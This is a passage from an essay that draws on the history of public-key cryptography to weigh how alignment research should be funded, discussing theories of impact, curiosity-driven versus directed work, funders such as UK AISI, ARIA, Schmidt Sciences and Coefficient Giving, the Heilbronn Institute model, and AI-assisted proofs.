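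No one knows how much research alignment needs, either. In the online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one participant's "very rough" guess is that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to solving the problem. If that is right and the deadline is near, work with short feedback loops may also fall short, so its shorter wait for results is no longer a strong reason to prefer it.

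### The dispute over theories of impact

Alignment researchers have argued about this for years, but few cite public-key cryptography, and none of the main pieces on either side mentions it. Richard Ngo, who comes closest to making the argument, uses Newton and Darwin instead.

The fullest defence of curiosity is *Please don't throw your mind away* (2023), by a researcher who writes as TsviBT. TsviBT worries about newcomers who are so alarmed by the risk from AI that they stop thinking about anything they can't justify. In the essay's dialogue, a newcomer who loves animal behaviour has dropped it to study machine learning. TsviBT thinks this is a mistake even for someone who cares only about alignment, because "your mind knows a lot about what's worth thinking about" that you can't put into words. People who must justify everything by its consequences either give up what they can't justify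 or lie about it. Koblitz made a similar complaint about mathematicians who claimed imaginary links to cryptography in their grant proposals.

One reader calls the habit of asking whether each new idea serves the goal a "tyranny of whys" that filters out almost all of them. Another adds that even very useful ideas look unpromising at first, so someone who asks about impact within seconds will drop them too early. A third objects that it seems convenient for all the essay's examples of fun to involve mathematics and physics.

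TsviBT's essay is about how a person thinks, not what a funder should ask. TsviBT also defends play by its results, arguing that it helps people combine ideas and that following your own sense of fun leads you to think about things others neglect. This amounts to a theory of impact for the habit of playing, though not for each thing a person plays with.

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, wants to understand neural networks completely. He thinks that open-ended exploration is unusually good at producing breakthroughs and that "the point of doing research is to make big bets with big payoffs". But he still gives reasons for his work. He argues that if we understand why a safety method works, we are more likely to know whether it will work on a different kind of AI system. He also points to measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a model with a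 circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models that it trained to be easier to understand.

Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind once shared this goal but have given it up. In the podcast host Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead". Nanda and colleagues now advise researchers to start from a theory of change, their name for a theory of impact, and to test their progress on a task using current models. The team drew this lesson from its work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into meaningful parts. They spent much of 2024 improving the tool's accuracy without learning whether it was useful. When they tried it on practical tasks, it often did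 no better than simpler methods.

They leave room for curiosity, but warn that "being intellectually satisfying isn't the same as being important". They suggest that researchers explore freely for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they have found. They respond to the objection that this sacrifices breakthroughs for quick wins by saying, "We think this might be true!" They would like some of the field to do undirected basic science, but they expect that too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it, and that the next researcher should therefore probably choose more directed work.

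In a comment on their post, Ngo replies that hardly anyone could have given a theory of change for the greatest breakthroughs before they happened. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Rohin Shah answers that the "vast, vast majority of progress" comes from small steps. Another commenter points out that curiosity also helped produce the AI systems that people now worry about.

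The cryptography case partly supports each side. Ngo is right about Fermat and Euler, who would have failed any such test. He is wrong if he means all important breakthroughs, since Diffie had his theory of change before he had an example of the function he wanted. The two-week rule also restricts ambitious work less than it may seem to, because Nanda and colleagues allow a researcher to keep the same hard problem and try a new approach every two weeks. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman did something close to this for several months, with Adleman testing their ideas by trying to break them. But they could work that way only because they knew exactly what would count as success.

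Gao and Nanda, unlike Hardy, both do mission-driven research, but they disagree about how far from the mission it should begin. The closest parallel to Hardy is a mathematician who begins with a question about AI and ends up working on the mathematics for its own sake. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* calls this nerdsnipe, and considers it harmless in one person but "a blight that stalls intellectual progress within entire disciplines". Its author thinks academic learning theory has stalled in this way. Gauss's successors did much the same for a century and a half, and cryptographers later used some of their results, but nobody had been counting on number theorists to solve a problem by a particular date.

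## What the case implies for how alignment research is funded

Several large funders of alignment research now pay for theory, some of it far removed from any working AI system. They differ in how much they ask applicants to say about how the work could be used, a question Hardy could not have answered about his number theory.

### What the funders ask for

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project, a grant fund that governments, AI companies and charities pay into. It began with a little over £15 million. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, new backers had raised the total to about £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the invited fields from most theoretical to most empirical, beginning with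 information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, and economics and game theory.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 teams applied, and that AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen applicants. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. AISI asks every applicant in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* to "outline pathways for impact" and to set out a well-defined problem, tangible outputs and a timetable. It then helped the shortlisted teams sharpen their theory of change. Merkle could have met most of these conditions in 1974, but he was an undergraduate, and AISI also looks for a track record.

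In February, UK AISI expected to open another funding round in the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

In its 2026 call, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $1 million, and of $1 million to $5 million or more for ambitious projects. Applicants didn't have to choose a question from the funder's list, but they had to give a "plausible argument" that success would reduce the risks from the most advanced AI systems. Schmidt Sciences also warned against vague plans that begin "we will explore" and proposals that don't explain what we would learn if the project failed.

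The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, makes the argument for usefulness at the level of the programme instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million effort to let AI agents prove that software and physical systems, such as power grids, behave safely. One strand funds theory. In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 thesis as programme director, Ammann explains that such systems mix many kinds of mathematics and the theorists are looking for one language that can describe them all. They draw on category theory, the abstract study of how mathematical structures relate. The projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include "Profunctors: A unified semantics for safeguarded AI".

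Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has made small grants and one very large one. Granted AI, a grants database, lists the funder's open call for technical safety research at roughly $40 million. Applicants begin with a 300-word expression of interest. At launch, Open Philanthropy described 21 research directions, including theoretical approaches.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works mainly on theory (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and until recently AISI's chief scientist, leads its research. Of the total, $108 million was given outright and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The two sides agreed on the grant within six weeks of their first conversation. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million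 AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, so the Resolution grant is about thirteen times that amount.

### Four things money can buy

The most obvious thing to fund is new basic theory. RSA needed hardly any, but elliptic-curve and lattice cryptography did. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours interview podcast that AI companies do hardly any theory on alignment because they have learned from long experience that experiments work. If he is right, alignment theory is about as neglected today as open cryptography was in 1970. That doesn't mean the work will succeed, though, and Irving grants that the companies may be right about experiments.

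Funders can also pay for work on stating problems exactly. Ellis's three tables and Diffie and Hellman's four requirements contained no number theory, but they gave people who knew some a question they could answer. UK AISI's alignment team has been trying to state alignment problems in this way. As a team member explains in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, the team starts from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It breaks the argument into the assumptions it depends on and tries to turn these into "crisp theoretical statements" or clean tests that many people can work on at once. UK AISI published the Alignment Project's agenda as a list of such problems, and acknowledges that the agenda treats debate and related methods in more detail than other areas.

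Yet the Alignment Project's rules make this work awkward to fund. AISI wants a problem statement that is already "well-defined", which a researcher can't supply if the goal of the project is to find the right definition. In 1969 Ellis could have told a funder that delivering keys cost too much, but not what kind of function would solve the problem.

Patterson's conversation with Cocks was unplanned and cost GCHQ almost nothing. Funders can make such conversations between people who have problems and people who know relevant theory more likely. AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who worked with them for four weeks to improve the proposal. It also offers successful teams an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. But applicants first had to choose a problem and explain it in 500 words, whereas Patterson explained the problem before Cocks had chosen anything. A funder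 could start the conversation earlier by paying alignment researchers to visit mathematics departments and describe their problems.

Resolution brings theorists together in one organisation, with people from AISI and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Resolution's founders think that learning theory may show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for, which methods like debate may supply. They also think time is short. If superintelligence is three years away, two separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so six times.

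The fourth thing for funders to pay for is sustained attempts to break proposed solutions. Adleman did this for Rivest and Shamir within a few months, but cryptographers took eleven years to break SIDH. In alignment, work of this kind revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, where neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument. Irving recalls that he hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI, where she had people debate physics questions in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She found flaws in the rules, fixed them and ran more debates, until she found a flaw she could not fix. Theorists could easily describe the problem once the experiments had revealed it.

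ARIA now pays for attacks directly. Its 2026 call had one track for teams that build and verify security-critical components and another for adversarial evaluation, but the targets are mostly software and hardware rather than alignment methods. Alignment has no obvious equivalent of the public list of RSA numbers, which anyone could try to factor and whose factors anyone could check. Grant criteria may also discourage such work. AISI looks for proposals that go "beyond incremental improvements". Factoring RSA-250 was incremental, since the team applied a known method to a number ten digits longer than the previous record, but cryptographers needed the result to choose key lengths.

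### The Heilbronn Institute

Cocks later tried to establish regular contact between GCHQ and university mathematicians. He told Chalkdust that while working at the agency he had too little time to keep up with new theory. As chief mathematician, he sponsored research posts at British universities, then set up the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research, which opened in Bristol in 2005.

Heilbronn fellows spend half their time on their own research and half on the institute's classified programme, according to the Heilbronn Institute's *Heilbronn Fellowships Further Particulars 2025* (2025). New fellows will work at Bristol, Imperial College London, King's College London or Manchester, and most will be pure mathematicians. The institute's *Heilbronn Research Fellowships* lists a three-year term and a starting salary of £46,982 to £53,753, which includes a £3,500 supplement for the unusual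 nature of the post. Fellows must be UK nationals and obtain security clearance.

About £25,000 of a £50,000 annual salary therefore pays for research that GCHQ does not choose and need not find useful. In return, the agency gets people who are still active in their fields and may recognise when one of its problems belongs there. Cocks was such a person in 1973, having just left a doctorate in number theory.

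There is little evidence of the institute's results. Newswise's *Future of mathematics on global stage looks brighter*, which announced £20 million of extra funding, reports that the institute had attracted more than 200 mathematicians, including over 90 research fellows, from some 25 universities. This suggests that plenty of mathematicians will accept the terms, but the figures don't measure what the research achieved, and outsiders can't judge the work done for GCHQ because it is secret.

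An alignment institute could copy the equal split without most of the secrecy, and would then have outside critics, whom Cocks and Williamson lacked. The split would also let mathematicians try alignment without giving up their careers. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment full time, which few people will do. But an alignment institute would have fewer already-stated problems to give new fellows than GCHQ does, so they might spend much of their directed time working out what to ask. Cocks also says that academics who join GCHQ have to learn to share half-finished ideas and not mind who gets the credit, and fellows with a vague problem would need that habit even more.

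### Who should have to state a theory of impact

A funder could require a theory of impact from every project, require one only for the programme as a whole, or reserve part of its budget for projects without one.

The inventors' history supports asking every alignment project which problem it aims to solve. Diffie, Hellman and Cocks were all working on a stated problem, and the theorems they used had already been published. A funder who expects powerful AI within ten years has another reason to ask, since few results of a kind that typically takes a century to be applied would be in use by then.

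Researchers can write a theory of impact for work they would have done anyway. Koblitz accused some mathematicians of this in the 1990s, and the temptation grows when a new fund is large compared with what a field usually receives. If another funder would have paid for a relabelled project, the alignment funder's grant adds very little. Relabelling also makes it harder to identify sincere applicants, because everyone learns to describe their work in the same way.

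Cocks applied old tools to a new problem, so doing that is not in itself relabelling. A better sign is whether the new problem has changed the research. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who lead one of the projects AISI funded, are applying existing theories of incentives and information to AI systems. They are also studying what happens when a designer can decide what an agent will forget, a question economists had little reason to ask before AI because no one can do this with people. Schmidt Sciences asks what a project would teach if it failed, which is also a useful test because someone who has changed only the title will probably struggle to answer.

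The later history of cryptography is the best argument for reserving a share of alignment funding for research whose uses can't be foreseen. Hasse, Minkowski and Kani could not have mentioned cryptography in a grant application, yet cryptographers came to depend on their theorems. A tenth of the Alignment Project's £27 million would pay for six average grants. If each produced one result with an independent 7 per cent chance of being useful to alignment within ten years, the chance that at least one would be useful is about 35 per cent.

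Even 7 per cent may be too high. Universities and research councils already pay for mathematics of this sort, and anyone can use the results for free. Six more grants would add very little to what they already fund, and the £2.7 million would be taken from work that has few other funders. This objection applies less to the Heilbronn Institute, because GCHQ pays for the fellows' own half of the week so that they remain mathematicians, and does not rely on the theorems they prove in it.

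RSA was funded under something closer to a requirement on the programme as a whole. Its inventors were pursuing a problem they had just read about, probably with general computer science grants. Under ARIA's thesis, similarly, a project on profunctors may make nobody safer on its own but still be worth funding as part of a larger plan. Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets "all of which could fail", any one of which would increase confidence in AI systems if it succeeded.

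The danger is that a programme can keep its research but replace the reason for it. ARIA's original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA moved £18 million set aside for training specialised models into mathematical tools, but left its existing contracts for theory and tools unchanged.

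Theory that is useful under two different plans is safer to fund than theory that depends on one. But an agency that had simply become attached to its mathematics would also keep funding it when the plan changed. ARIA also cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems, which the new plan no longer supported, and this counts in its favour. A director can make the agency's reasons easier to judge by stating in advance what finding would end each strand of research.

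A large programme also puts more work at risk if its director is wrong. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. Resolution's founders admit that they may compete with smaller groups for experienced researchers, and they don't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. That hiring policy would probably have ruled out Merkle at Berkeley and Cocks in his first weeks at GCHQ. A small part of the grant is meant to support outside researchers, which may help.

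Requiring a theory of impact for the programme as a whole, rather than from each applicant, fits the history best. It lets researchers like Rivest, Shamir and Adleman change direction when they read something new, while someone still has to explain why the programme is worth funding. Individual applicants should instead have to explain what would count as failure, which is harder to relabel than a promise of impact.

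### If proofs become cheap

AI systems can now do some of the mathematics that these funders pay for. Resolution's founders point to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which AI recently helped disprove. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can check it. Resolution therefore plans to spend heavily on computing as well as on a staff of 40 to 80. It hoped to raise $100 to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if automation goes well.

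A machine that proved theorems would have been of little use to Ellis in 1970, because the theorems he needed were already in print. A machine with a knowledge of number theory could have helped him more. It might have suggested factoring at once if someone had explained the problem as clearly as Patterson explained it to Cocks. Such a machine might also have taken less than eleven years to find that Kani's theorem broke SIDH. So AI systems may help match problems with theory, which funders now try to do by introducing people to one another. But a machine that only answers questions would not have replaced Ellis and Diffie, because they contributed the question.

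The theorists who expect most from these tools say much the same. Resolution's founders write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that today's systems have less judgement about what to prove than the best human researchers, and that mistakes of judgement are hard to catch. Even a correct theorem about alignment describes a simplified AI system, so someone has to test whether real ones behave like it. Ammann similarly argues that in software, as AI systems produce more of the proofs, safety depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must check carefully.

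*Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* suggests that even a machine that reports only whether a statement is provable would be useful, because it would show which definitions lead to interesting theorems. A machine that also supplied proofs would probably help more, but the piece raises the worry that only reading proofs would give its author and their research fellows much less practice at thinking about the subject than writing them has. In the comments, a reader describes a famous conjecture as a bet that anyone who solves it will have to develop a theory on the way. If a machine settles the question by standard methods, mathematicians get the answer without the theory. The reader suspects that this has happened with recent AI proofs, but distrusts mathematicians who say so, because they have a motive to play down the results.

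The number field sieve relies on the theory of number fields, which Kummer and Dedekind developed partly because of Fermat's last theorem. Cryptographers need that theory, although they don't need the theorem itself. If a machine had given Kummer a short proof of the theorem, he would have had less reason to develop the theory. But any proof might have had to contain the theory, and a machine that could also explain its ideas would have taught him more than the result alone.

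When proofs are easy to produce, funders therefore have less reason to pay people to settle existing conjectures, and more reason to pay them to state new ones and check whether the answers apply to real AI systems. Funders would still need to support some people who prove theorems themselves, because mathematicians have so far learned to judge which questions are worth asking by proving theorems. Heilbronn fellowships already fund such practice in the half of the time that fellows spend on their own research.
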